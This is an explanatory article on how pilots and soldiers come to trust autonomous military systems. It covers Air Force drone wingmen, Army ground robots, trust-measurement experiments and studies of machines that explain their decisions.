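When AI flies a pilot's own jet, she can feel a bad turn and switch the AI off, but she can do neither with a drone flying beside her. The US Air Force is buying such drones, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), to fight alongside crewed fighters. They can carry missiles, and software flies them while a pilot in another aircraft gives the orders.

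### What a drone wingman does

The Air Force wants to put more aircraft and missiles in the air without risking more pilots. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Kill More, Die Less’* describes how a fighter pilot might manage a handful of collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) that disrupt air defences so crewed jets behind them can slip into enemy territory. CCAs could also scout ahead and share what their sensors detect.

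The pilot sets tasks and leaves the flying to the drone. In one test flight, an older drone stood in for a CCA, and the F-22 pilot had it fly patrols, change its route and carry out simulated engagements (The Aviationist, *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test*, 2026). An F-22 pilot first controlled a real CCA in October 2026 (Trevithick, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*, 2026).

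A human always decides whether to release a weapon, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. After that decision, the drone can carry out the firing sequence by itself within limits the pilot has set. Requiring a human decision guards against a drone firing on its own initiative, but it is less effective when the drone misidentifies a target, because the pilot may know about the target only from the drone's sensors. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also decided to fire, based on a mistaken symbol.

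### Why a separate aircraft is harder to trust

A pilot knows what her drone wingman is doing only from what she can see and what it sends by radio. If it stops transmitting, she can't easily tell whether the radio has failed, an enemy is jamming the signal, or the drone has crashed.

She also has no stick for taking control of the drone. Suppose a drone 300 metres away drifts towards her at 50 metres a second. It will reach her in six seconds. If she takes two seconds to notice and three to find the right command on a tablet, and the drone takes one to respond, she has no time left, so she would do better to turn her own jet away.

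A pilot leading a CCA also faces a different choice from the one in Okamura and Yamada's test, because she cannot fly the drone by hand. She can give it the task, take her own jet into danger or leave the task undone. If the drone has a 60% chance of silencing a radar and she has an 80% chance, she may still be right to send the drone, because she could die in the attempt. But if she then flies past the radar assuming it has been silenced, her life depends on the drone's success, and she may not learn that it failed until a missile is on its way.

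### From simulators to a large exercise

The Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, works out how to use CCAs before ordinary squadrons get them. It began as a detachment in 2023 and became a squadron in June 2025, according to Task & Purpose. AVweb's *U.S. Air Force Activates Experimental Operations Unit* reports that the unit planned to simulate missions first and then verify the results in live flights.

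Its members soon ran live flights themselves. In a California exercise with Anduril's CCA, the YFQ-44A, they prepared and controlled every flight without an engineer or test pilot in charge, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. In July 2026 they took the YFQ-44A and its General Atomics counterpart, the YFQ-42A, to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Conducts ACE Exercise with CCAs at Creech AFB* (2026) says the purpose was to operate the drones outside a traditional test setting, with crewed aircraft flying nearby.

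Engineers introduced weapons in stages too. They flew the YFQ-44A with an inert missile to check its handling, then tested in simulation whether it carried out operators' commands precisely. The aircraft fired a real missile, at a digital target, only after these tests.

In November CCAs flew in formation with one another for the first time and practised fighting beyond visual range, as Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. In early December two drones of each type flew to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters. Trevithick and Altman (2026) report in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that the Air Force has ordered both types into production. It wants at least 500 CCAs by 2032 and expects to field the first toward the end of the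 decade.

Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the unit's director of operations, said small steps like Emerald Flag are where "you get the intangibles like trust in the CCA". *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall also expects trust to come from simulations and exercises. A pilot who has already seen a drone fly a patrol in a simulator can more easily notice when it does something odd in the air. However, one squadron has had most of this experience, so the pilots who will lead hundreds of CCAs will have to learn much of what it knows second-hand, as F-16 pilots did with Auto-GCAS.

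Pilots may also get the drones before all the faults are fixed. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the purchase of fighters, said that an "85% solution" today is far better than a perfect one that never arrives. If squadrons receive CCAs that still have faults, how pilots react to early errors will matter a great deal.

### What 166 pilots expected to go wrong

Before the first CCA flew, researchers interviewed 131 F-16 pilots and 35 F-22 pilots, mostly about the ground-collision avoidance systems already in their jets. The pilots then read a description of a robotic wingman that would fly itself and follow high-level commands from the flight leader, and researchers asked them what would be the biggest barrier to trusting it.

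Both groups worried most about workload. A fighter pilot already has to fly, talk on the radio and follow the battle, and many did not want to lead a drone as well. The F-16 pilots also doubted the drone's reliability and disliked that it had no human decision-maker on board. The F-22 pilots shared the concern about the missing human and asked whether a drone could adapt to a situation nobody had planned for. Some pilots feared that hackers would break into the drone or that it would collide with them.

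The same pilots also considered a system that would automatically steer their jets away from mid-air collisions. Their objections to it were mostly about performance, such as whether it would interrupt them in a dogfight. With the wingman, they also worried about what it would decide and who would answer for its decisions. A long record of safe flying could remove most of their objections to the collision system but only some of those to the wingman.

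The workload problem remains unsolved. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey said in December 2026 that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming operators (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). He wants controls as intuitive as a phone's. A pilot could trust a drone to do its job well and still refuse to fly with it because directing it would require too much of her attention. More trust would reduce only the work of checking on the drone.

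The interviews are a good guide to pilots' worries but a weaker one to how they will behave, since none had flown with such a drone. Their opinions could also change quickly. After the interviews, an expert showed some pilots a video of the mid-air collision-avoidance system working during a close, high-speed pass, and their trust in it rose almost at once. The researchers recommended showing pilots the system's failures as well, which would lower their trust but teach them its limits.

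### Pilots as parents of a developing machine

*The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* reports interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates that behave unethically. While a machine was still developing, the pilots saw themselves as something like its parents and would feel responsible for what it did, so an unethical action might not lower their trust in it. The same action probably would lower their trust once they felt the machine had matured.

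If a drone in its first month with the squadron chose a route that drew enemy fire towards a village, the pilot might blame herself for a careless instruction. Two years later, she would be more likely to blame the drone. To trust it again, she would want to understand how it had reached its decision, although the pilots doubted they could follow a machine's reasoning. She would also expect some sign that it was improving or planned to improve.

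The larger set of interviews suggests a limit to this patience. Even before a drone wingman had made any mistakes, those pilots named reliability and poor decisions as reasons to distrust it. They might forgive a drone that errs in training but refuse to take it into combat. But they did not start with the high expectations that make a first error damaging to trust. Pilots will probably lose less trust in a drone after its first errors if their squadron introduces it as unfinished than if the squadron promises a finished product.

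A forgiving pilot can still come to trust a drone too much, because blaming herself for its error does not make the drone less likely to repeat it. Suppose a new drone succeeds at 15 of its first 20 tasks. In Guo and Yang's model, with the starting values used earlier, a pilot who excuses all five failures ends with trust of 0.89. A pilot who gives each failure three times the weight of a success ends at 0.50. The drone succeeded 75% of the time, so the first pilot trusts it too much and the second too little.

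### Whether distrust spreads from one drone to the others

A pilot leading several drones also has to decide how much to trust the rest after one makes an error. In earlier laboratory experiments, psychologists found that one unreliable part of a system lowered people's trust in all its parts, which they call the pull-down effect. People seemed to take a mental shortcut and judge the whole system by its worst part. If fighter pilots did the same, one faulty drone could lead them to stop using three good ones.

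*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment by Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues, who tested 13 experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. Each pilot flew six scenarios with four drone wingmen (CCAs), which gave 24 observations of a drone for each pilot. In four scenarios one of the drones made errors, and in the other two all four drones were reliable. The pilots watched for errors, reported unusual behaviour and picked one drone to strike a ground target. The researchers measured the pilots' trust in the drones and their mental workload.

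An unreliable drone did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the reliable ones, but it did raise their workload. Pilots who trusted a drone more reported a lower workload. The researchers also gave some drones different names and suggested that they had different capabilities, expecting this to help pilots tell them apart, but it made no detectable difference.

Lyons warned against relying on one small study. A simple comparison of two ratings from each of 13 pilots has an 80% chance of detecting an average drop in trust only if the drop is fairly large, about 0.85 points or more if individual pilots' changes have a standard deviation of one point. The repeated scenarios may have made this experiment somewhat more sensitive, but it could still have missed a mild pull-down effect.

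The conflict with the laboratory results is also hard to explain. The researchers attribute it to the pilots' expertise, which is plausible because flight leaders already judge human wingmen individually. But the task was also more realistic than the earlier ones, and no novices flew it for comparison.

Keeping trust in the other drones was right in this experiment because they were reliable, but it might be wrong in combat. CCAs of the same type will probably run the same software, so an error by one may mean that the others are prone to it too. Suppose one in five errors comes from a flaw that all four drones share, and that this flaw makes each drone err half the time. After one drone errs, there is at least a 10% chance that the next will make the same error.

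If she then sees the other three behave correctly in the same conditions, the chance that they share the flaw falls from 20% to about 3%. Lyons's pilots could watch all four drones, which may be why a single failure did not make them worry about the rest. A pilot has less reason to be calm if her other drones have not yet faced the same conditions.

### A trust rating taken during the mission

Researchers cannot track a pilot's trust in a drone wingman by counting takeovers, because the pilot has no controls to take over, and a long questionnaire would interrupt the mission. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) therefore tried asking repeatedly for a single number. This Continuous Online Numerical Score runs from 1, for no trust in the machine's advice, to 5, for total trust.

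The 28 volunteers, five of whom had flown drones or operated their sensors, directed simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. They could press a key to raise or lower their rating whenever it changed, and a prompt flashed 30 seconds after each report. The software suggested routes, switching between good and poor ones every three minutes without notice. Some poor routes led through smoke that could damage the drones.

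Volunteers could read each set of suggestions before deciding, accept one suggestion unread, or reject the whole set unread. Hartzler and colleagues treated accepting a suggestion unread as a sign of high trust, reading the set as a sign of fairly low trust, and rejecting it unread as a sign of very low trust. They did not count a decision made after reading as a sign of trust, because by then the volunteer had seen the route.

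Volunteers read 81% of the 841 sets of suggested routes. They rejected 96 sets unread and accepted only 23 unread. They were more likely to accept a set unread when their latest rating was high, but the relationship was modest and rests on few cases. When a volunteer accepted a set unread, the software also picked one of its routes at random, which even a trusting person might dislike.

The ratings did not predict how well volunteers did in the mission. This is unsurprising because the volunteers checked four-fifths of the advice, which protected them from misplaced trust. After checking, they accepted good routes much more often than poor ones. Hartzler and colleagues suspect that the volunteers checked so much because they had time. A fighter pilot under attack would have less time to check, so her trust would matter more.

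In *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms*, Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues (2024) used the same data to try to infer trust from eye movements. They left out six of the 28 volunteers because those six hardly changed their ratings. Such flat ratings might mean that a person's trust was steady, or that the person was too busy or too bored to press the key.

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, collected trust ratings in an F-16 simulator. Fourteen military pilots and 14 novices led four collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) on missions to destroy enemy air defences. The drones combined their sensor data to classify five contacts as real targets or decoys. Participants could check each drone's data separately and learned after each decision whether they had been right.

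The average rating was 3.82 in missions where the advice was accurate or began that way, and 2.37 in the others. Participants also followed the advice more often in the missions with better advice. But the rating was not significantly related to how often a participant followed the advice or how many contacts they identified correctly. Scores on a longer questionnaire after each mission were related to both. By then participants knew how the mission had gone, so their answers may partly reflect the result.

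How often people follow advice is also a poor measure of trust when they can check the advice first. A pilot who distrusts the drones, checks their data and finds that they are right will follow their advice as often as a pilot who never checks. The first experiment distinguished between these cases, which may be why the rating predicted behaviour there.

In two of the four F-16 missions, the accuracy of the advice changed partway through. Participants' ratings did not change significantly in response and stayed close to their starting level. A pilot who did the same in combat would keep trusting drones after an enemy had begun to deceive the drones' sensors. However, participants judged the system afresh when a new mission began.

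### What a software update does to earned trust

An update can change how a drone behaves without changing how it looks, so a pilot who trusted the old version has to decide how much to trust the new one. Updates will be frequent, since designers made CCAs modular so the Air Force could upgrade them quickly, and the experimental unit's commander wants to "rapidly iterate". DARPA's engineers changed the software of the AI-flown F-16 throughout its test flights.

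Suppose the old version flew 300 times and the new one has flown 20 times, all without a serious failure. The table uses the exact form of the rule of three to show what the combined record proves.

| Share of the old record that still applies | Flights that count | Highest failure rate consistent with the record |
|---|---|---|
| All | 320 | 0.9% |
| Half | 170 | 1.7% |
| None | 20 | 14% |

The right row depends on what the engineers changed. Almost all the evidence about formation flying still applies if they changed only how the drone stores its maintenance data, but very little applies if they retrained the software that decides how close to fly to other jets. Retraining can also change behaviour they meant to leave alone, so they may not know which row is right until they test the new version.

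A pilot who carries all her trust over to an updated drone can take a long time to notice that the update made it worse. In Guo and Yang's model, 300 successes bring her trust to 0.99. If the new version fails on one flight in ten, her trust stays above 0.90 for nearly 160 flights, including about 15 failures. A newcomer who starts at 0.50 reaches about 0.71 after 20 flights with the same drone. The newcomer underrates the drone but is far more likely to be watching when it fails.

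Participants in the F-16 simulator did the opposite and reset their trust with each mission. This made sense because the accuracy of the advice kept changing in that experiment, but pilots who did the same after every update would discard good evidence. Scielzo and Lin expect people to carry over more trust when a system is consistently good or bad, and squadrons' drones will presumably be less erratic than those in the experiment.

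After an error, the pilots who saw themselves as parents might take an update as the sign of improvement they wanted. They might also treat every new version as a child again and keep excusing its mistakes. A unit could guard against this by deciding before an update which errors would justify going back to the old version.

To rebuild pilots' trust on better grounds, the unit could first tell them what had changed and why. It could then run the old and new versions through the same simulated missions, including those in which the old version had failed and some that neither had faced, to show pilots where their old expectations no longer held. The first live flights should mix hard tasks with easy ones, because early performance can set a pilot's trust for the rest of a mission and perhaps for longer, and a week of easy patrols could make pilots overconfident.

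The unit should also keep a separate record for each version and share it across the fleet. If 500 CCAs each flew twice a week, they would make 3,000 flights in three weeks. If they flew them all without a failure, that would put the failure rate below about 0.1%. If the Air Force updated the drones every week, no version would get past 1,000 flights, and even a clean record would only put its failure rate below about 0.3%. More frequent updates may make the drones better, but they leave pilots with less evidence about the version they are flying with.

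Updating only part of the fleet at first would limit the harm from a bad version, but a pilot might then lead two drones with the old software and two with the new. Lyons's pilots could judge a faulty drone separately from good ones after watching them all, but giving the drones different names had no detectable effect on their trust. A version number on the display might not be enough either, so pilots would need to practise with mixed groups before leading one in combat.

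## Army units and ground robots

Bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan were sending robots towards explosives long before any pilot led a drone wingman. The robots were simple and remote-controlled, and an operator might use the same one for months. The teams came to depend on their robots and sometimes grew fond of them. The crews who tested the Army's armed robotic vehicles in 2018 and 2020 had more advanced machines, but only a training course and a short trial to get to know them. They stayed wary and did many tasks by hand.

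### Life with a bomb-disposal robot

For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal specialists, 22 men and one woman, for about 40 minutes each. They had served for 13 years on average. She asked about their work, training and robots, then looked for patterns in the transcripts.

All 23 defined a robot as a tool, device or machine, but many had given theirs a name, gender or personality. One sergeant called his robot Elly and coaxed it aloud while it pulled bombs apart. Another called his Fido because he looked after it like a dog. Three men who slept in their truck five or six nights a week named the robot in the aisle Danielle, as a joke about their loneliness. People were more likely to name a robot they had worked with for a long time. A Navy team leader noticed that his younger team named its robots and his older team did not.

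After a bomb destroyed one airman's robot, someone put up a sign at the base, written in the robot's voice, asking him why he had killed it. Armstrong reports in *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield* that some soldiers told Carpenter they had held a funeral. But their first reaction to a loss was usually anger, because they had lost an important tool and might have to approach the next bomb themselves. The Navy team leader felt angry, a little sad, and glad that the bomb had hit the robot and not his team.

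Soldiers could be fond of a robot without being confident in it. The robots lost radio contact, ran out of power and sometimes spun in circles for no reason anyone could find. One soldier said that if his team felt anything towards its robot, it was anger and frustration. When the video cut out, the woman in the study would stop, take a breath, turn the cameras to see where the robot was, and start again.

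The teams used these unreliable robots because the alternative was to put on a bomb suit and walk up to the explosive. A technician, like a pilot who sends a drone against a radar, can sensibly rely on a machine that is less likely to succeed than she is. If the robot can deal with 70% of bombs, sending it first means she has to approach only three in ten herself, and the losses when it fails are mostly robots.

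### Whether affection changed decisions

The interviewees said the risk of losing a robot did not affect whether they sent it into danger. The sergeant who worked with Elly gave a more qualified answer. He would always rather lose a robot than a person, but each robot had its own quirks, and if a bomb destroyed one he had used for four months, he would have to learn another. That is a practical reason to protect a familiar robot, and it might have applied equally to one he disliked.

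Carpenter is less sure that affection is harmless. She told Armstrong that attachment to something "will affect your decision-making", and she worries that soldiers may hesitate to risk robots that look more like people or animals. Her interviews can't settle the question because she did not watch the teams at work, and people who pride themselves on cool judgement may not notice or admit a few seconds' hesitation. Researchers could test this in training by comparing how quickly operators send a familiar, named robot and an identical spare towards the same simulated bomb.

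Affection might also do some good. Fido's operator kept it clean, charged and safely stowed, which probably made it more reliable. However, he said he did this because he would have to do the robot's job if it broke.

Some operators described the robot as an extension of their own hands, and colleagues could tell who was driving from the way it moved. Operators who trust a remote-controlled robot are therefore partly trusting their own driving, and they lose that source of confidence when the robot drives itself.

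### Four days with an armed robot

In October 2018 a crew of soldiers and a crew of Marines tested the Army's Robotic Wingman at Fort Benning, Georgia. In *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)*, Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2019) describe how five people in one Humvee controlled a second, armed Humvee with nobody inside. An engineer drove the crewed vehicle. The other four were a commander, a scout who located targets with a long-range sensor, an operator who drove the robot and a gunner who fired its weapon. The robot could follow a route by itself, but the commander had to authorise each shot and the gunner had to pull the trigger.

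Over four days the crews had lessons in a classroom, a simulator and the vehicles. They practised first without ammunition and then with blanks, and fired live rounds only with the robot's wheels blocked.

The researchers logged technical faults in 13 of 15 runs. Video froze, the gun misfired, and once it kept firing after the gunner released the safety switch. The crews said that losing contact with the robot damaged their trust and that the unreliable weapon made them feel unsafe.

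They also saw the gun and its camera jump when they switched between safe and armed. Engineers had designed some of this movement. If the gunner disarmed the weapon and then gripped the control, the gun rose to a surveillance position. The engineers had not expected crews to disarm the weapon between targets, which was standard practice for the soldiers and Marines, so the designed movement looked erratic to the gunner. When the robot lost contact, the screen showed the loss but gave the crew no instructions.

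The crews wanted the real vehicle to have an autonomous feature they had used in the simulator, which swung the gun towards a target the scout had marked. Engineers had left it off because it did not point the real gun accurately. If the engineers had switched it on, the trust the crews had gained in the simulator would have been misplaced.

The U.S. Army's *Research suggests soldiers, AI are trusting one another* describes a simulated Wingman study, conducted with West Point cadets, in which crews and AI agents showed trust and cohesion. Simulator results like these call for caution because a simulated gun doesn't endanger anyone when it moves suddenly.

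The crews at Fort Benning asked to practise handling failures, including a lost connection. They also wanted more varied exercises, because repeating one scenario could make them overconfident. Patriot crews had needed the same kind of training before 2003.

### The gunnery test at Fort Carson

In 2020 soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, tested newer armed robots called Robotic Combat Vehicles. In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022) studied four crews, each made up of an operator and a gunner. The crews controlled the robots from inside modified armoured vehicles operated by four other soldiers. All the crews trained in simulators and then on the real vehicles.

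The robot crews had to find, identify and destroy targets with live fire. Evaluators scored each engagement out of 100, and a crew needed 70 to qualify. The crews qualified in 23 of the 28 engagements reported. Three crews scored between 600 and 685 out of 700. The least experienced crew scored 299 because it was slow to identify and hit targets.

Despite these scores, the soldiers' trust in the robots was low. They rated them from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

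| Quality of the robot | Operators' average | Gunners' average |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| Safety | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| Trustworthiness | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Autonomous capability | 1.43 | 2.00 |

Trust in the cameras and other systems that showed crews their surroundings was somewhat higher, with averages from 26 to 52 out of 100 depending on the soldier's job. Brewer and colleagues report that soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the technology even after substantial training. In reviews after the exercises, the soldiers blamed safety concerns, unreliable equipment and unexplained system faults.

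Because the soldiers did so much by hand, the high scores mostly measure how well people could fight with a remote-controlled vehicle. They don't show that the machine was capable and the soldiers trusted it too little. The autonomous driving mode also had a speed limit for safety, so an operator in a timed exercise had good reason to avoid it. To find out whether the soldiers were too wary, the Army would have to send crews over the same course with and without the autonomy.

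The researchers also transcribed the crews' speech in four runs and used software to count different types of words. Words about perception, such as "look" and "heard", typically made up 6–8% of what crews said, compared with about 2.7% of ordinary language. In the lowest-scoring run they made up about 4%. The better crews also spoke more formally.

Brewer and colleagues suggest that such words could indicate how well a crew is working and perhaps how much its members trust the system, but four runs are too few to establish either. A crew that finds more targets has more to talk about, so the words may result from good performance. They are also an unclear sign of trust, since a crew might describe everything it sees because it doubts what the cameras show.

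### Why familiarity had different effects

Time can't fully explain the difference in trust between the bomb-disposal teams and the vehicle crews, though it is the obvious difference between the two groups. Some of Carpenter's interviewees had long experience with robots and still did not trust them, while the Wingman crews wanted the automatic aiming feature after only a few days. In Guo and Yang's model, with the weights used earlier, trust in a robot that works 70% of the time settles at about 0.44, however long the soldier uses it.

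The machines also differed in maturity. Bomb-disposal robots were standard equipment, whereas the Wingman's engineers were still updating its simulator three days before training began. Pilots were slow to accept even Auto-GCAS, which reached squadrons after decades of development.

More recent Army trials have had similar trouble with unfinished machines. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports data from 114 soldiers at six events. At one, 18 soldiers used drones to drop practice munitions until all three drones broke. An armed four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers assigned to it completed a round of practice. An analysis of the answers to the researchers' new questionnaire suggested that it might not clearly measure trust. Low ratings in such trials may accurately reflect the prototype's performance, but they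 poorly predict how soldiers will treat a finished robot.

Failures were also easier to recognise in the simpler machines. An operator who steers a robot left and sees it turn right knows that something is wrong, even if she does not know why. When an automated gun moves unexpectedly, the cause could be a fault, a design feature or a command from someone else in the crew. A robot that correctly explained its actions might help the crew tell these causes apart.

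Finally, soldiers had more to lose by rejecting the bomb-disposal robot, because without it someone had to approach the bomb. At Fort Carson, an operator who switched off the autonomous driving stayed inside the same armoured vehicle and could make the robot go faster. The bomb-disposal teams' heavy reliance and the vehicle crews' manual driving are therefore weak evidence of how much either group trusted its robots. Because the groups differed in all these ways at once, nobody can say how much each difference affected their use of the robots.

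### How trust spreads through a crew

The gunners at Fort Carson rated the robot's autonomous capability low, although they had never used its autonomous driving. Brewer and colleagues think the operators may have influenced them. But the gunners rated the robot much higher for safety and trustworthiness than the operators did, so they did not simply copy the operators' opinions. They were also in the same vehicle as the operators and might have noticed the driving problems themselves.

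A gunner busy with targets can't test the robot's driving, so it often makes sense to learn from the operator, who knows more about it. But a crew can mistake one person's experience for several people's. In Guo and Yang's model, with the earlier starting values and weights, a commander who has seen the robot succeed ten times has a trust of 0.86. One failure lowers it to 0.71. If three soldiers each tell her about that failure and she counts it as three, her trust falls to 0.52 instead. The Patriot crews were similarly misled when two batteries reported the same false missile.

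Crews can also correct such mistakes. When one of the Navy team leader's bomb-disposal teams returned from a job, everyone gathered to discuss what it had done, what it had missed and what it could have done differently, and those who had stayed behind asked questions. A discussion like this could have helped the Wingman crews realize that the gun jumped after they disarmed it, especially if an engineer had been there. The Wingman crews asked to stay together throughout training, even for lessons on one person's job, so that each member would understand what the others needed.

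A crew's average trust in a robot can be misleading. If the operator's trust is 0.3 and the gunner's is 0.9, the average is 0.6, but the robot will probably not drive itself because the operator decides whether it does. When any member can veto a decision, the least trusting member matters most. Researchers therefore need to know who controls each function as well as how much each member trusts it.

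Researchers are also looking for ways to track crew trust without interrupting soldiers with questionnaires. In *Potential Indicators of Team Trust*, Crowell, Forster and colleagues (2023) compared soldiers' answers about trust with about 300 measures of their physiology, speech and behaviour in a combat-vehicle simulator. Trust between people was related to how much they talked, the emotional tone of their words and how closely their speaking styles matched. Trust in the autonomous systems was related to how descriptive the soldiers' speech was. Heart rate and breathing were related to both kinds of trust.

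These results are leads for further study, because about 15 of the 300 measures would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance even if none were related to trust. The different speech patterns still suggest that a crew's trust in one another and its trust in the robot need separate measures, since soldiers who trust one another completely may correctly agree that their robot is dangerous.

### The 2026 breaching trials

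The Army now wants robots to help with breaching, which means opening a path through mines and other obstacles, often under fire. In August 2026, soldiers at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, tested autonomous trucks, robotic breaching equipment, mine detectors, drone swarms and defences against drones for this task in Project Sandhills 2.0 (Oliverio, 2026, *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*). One anti-drone turret needed a person's authorisation to act.

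In July the Army chose four companies to build prototypes that can breach minefields while their operators are out of sight. It plans to assess them with a unit in early 2027. In October it ordered the creation of a command for autonomous systems. The command's priorities for fielding by fiscal year 2028 include breaching and robotic combat vehicles.

Breaching a minefield demands a different kind of trust from bomb disposal. When a bomb-disposal robot gets stuck, the failure is obvious, but a breaching robot can miss a mine and report that the lane is clear. If it has a 99% chance of removing each mine, independently of the others, it still has an 18% chance of leaving at least one in a lane with 20 mines. The soldiers who drive through next need to know how likely the whole lane is to be clear, and they may not have watched the robot clear it.

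They may also have had little time to learn how the robot behaves. Oliverio cites two retired soldiers, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, who argue that autonomy will change how a brigade fights only when the brigade has many systems doing many jobs. A soldier in such a brigade could work with several unfamiliar robots in a day, so she would have to rely on other people's experience far more than the sergeant who spent four months learning one robot's quirks.

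### Enough trust for the mission

In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) argue that human-robot teams should aim for "trust satisficing", which means keeping trust good enough for the task at hand. Much research on these teams instead concerns how to repair trust after a robot makes a mistake, for instance with an apology or an explanation. Webb and Hunt focus mainly on emergency work such as search and rescue, but also discuss defence.

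Their argument starts from the fact that the trust threshold can rise even when the robot has done nothing wrong, as it did for the Canadian test pilots at landing. A crew might trust a robotic truck to cross an empty field but not to drive past soldiers on foot, even though the truck has made no mistake to apologise for.

The crew could raise its trust, perhaps by checking how the truck has behaved near people before, or lower the trust it needs by steering the truck remotely. If the truck faces conditions it handles badly, Webb and Hunt say the team should reduce its trust, for example by warning everyone of the truck's limits. They want teams to agree before a mission on when people will take more control, and to review those choices afterwards.

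The proposal fits the vehicle trials better than trust repair does, because an apology would not have made the Wingman's gun safe. The crew could have used the robot for simple driving with the gun unloaded, gaining experience without having to trust the weapon.

But trust that is high enough for the mission may not be calibrated to the robot's performance. A commander in a hurry may try to raise the crew's trust by reassuring them, even though the robot is no better than before. Webb and Hunt also suggest that a robot could estimate how much people trust it and try to repair their trust if they watch it more closely or override it more often. But closer monitoring and more frequent overrides are sensible responses to a robot that is performing badly, so the robot would need evidence that the crew was wrong before trying to change their minds.

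Measuring trust during a mission is also difficult. In one experiment, 22 people each searched a large room with two wheeled robots, and researchers interrupted communications in one condition. Changes in trust correlated with how closely people's movements matched those of the robot they used most. Webb and Hunt hope such movements could give early warning of falling trust, but acknowledge that the evidence for this and similar measures needs strengthening. The measure would also be of little use to a crew sitting in another vehicle.

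Taking control is the safest of their options because it does not require anyone to trust the robot more. It does require a free operator and a working connection. The Wingman's operator often had too little to do, but a soldier responsible for five robots could not steer them all. If an enemy jams the signal, nobody can take over, so a crew would have to decide beforehand what the robot should do. Stopping is usually safe on a firing range, but a robot that stops in the only cleared lane of a minefield could trap everyone behind it under fire.

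## Experiments on machines that explain themselves

With a short message on the screen, the Robotic Wingman's crews might have known whether their gun had malfunctioned or was moving as its engineers intended. Researchers use the term "transparency" for information about what a machine is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. They have tested it in simulated missions, often with students, to see whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad. Explanations often help, but much of the gain comes from people accepting good advice more often, and people do not reliably get better at rejecting bad advice.

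### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report from the Army Research Laboratory, divides what a machine can show its operator into three levels. The levels are based on the engineer Mica Endsley's description of how a person keeps track of a changing situation. For example, a fighter pilot sees three enemy aircraft flying close together, works out what they are trying to do, and predicts whether they will attack. Chen and colleagues wanted operators to understand the machine itself in the same three ways.

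Suppose a robot carrying supplies turns off its planned road. It could send these three messages, one for each level.

| Level | What the operator learns | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the machine is doing | "Leaving the road. Taking the river track to the rally point." |
| 2 | Why | "A drone reported that the road bridge is blocked. The river track is the shortest way round." |
| 3 | What it expects, and how uncertain that is | "Arrival expected at 14:20, twelve minutes late. The track may be flooded, which could add twenty minutes." |

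A soldier who knows that engineers cleared the bridge an hour ago can see from the second message that the robot is wrong. She would know only that it had turned off the road if she had just the first message. A commander who needs the supplies by 14:30 would learn the most from the third message.

Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time may need only the first and third of the three. The Auto-GCAS chevrons work roughly this way, showing that a pull-up is approaching without explaining the calculation behind it.

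Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency always to raise trust, because an operator who better understands an unreliable machine should trust it less. They judge a display by how often people accept the machine's advice when it is right and how often they reject it when it is wrong, rather than by how much people trust the machine.

### Choosing between two plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) measured both rates. Participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles on military missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Every participant completed eight missions with each of three displays, and the agent's recommendation was wrong in three of each set of eight. The participants were college students, according to *Situation awareness-based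 agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of the Army's experiments.

The simplest display showed only the plan, such as a search of one sector by a friendly boat. The second added the agent's reasons, including the vehicles' speed and capabilities, in a text box and a segmented chart. The third added uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

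The table uses rates from *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency. The last column combines these rates, given that the agent was right five times in eight.

| Display | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
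| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Students who saw only the plan did little better than the 63% they would have got right by accepting every plan. Showing them the reasons as well raised their acceptance of right plans and their rejection of wrong ones by similar amounts. Adding the uncertainty raised rejection of wrong plans by 14 percentage points but hardly changed acceptance of right ones. Neither the students' workload nor the time they took to decide increased.

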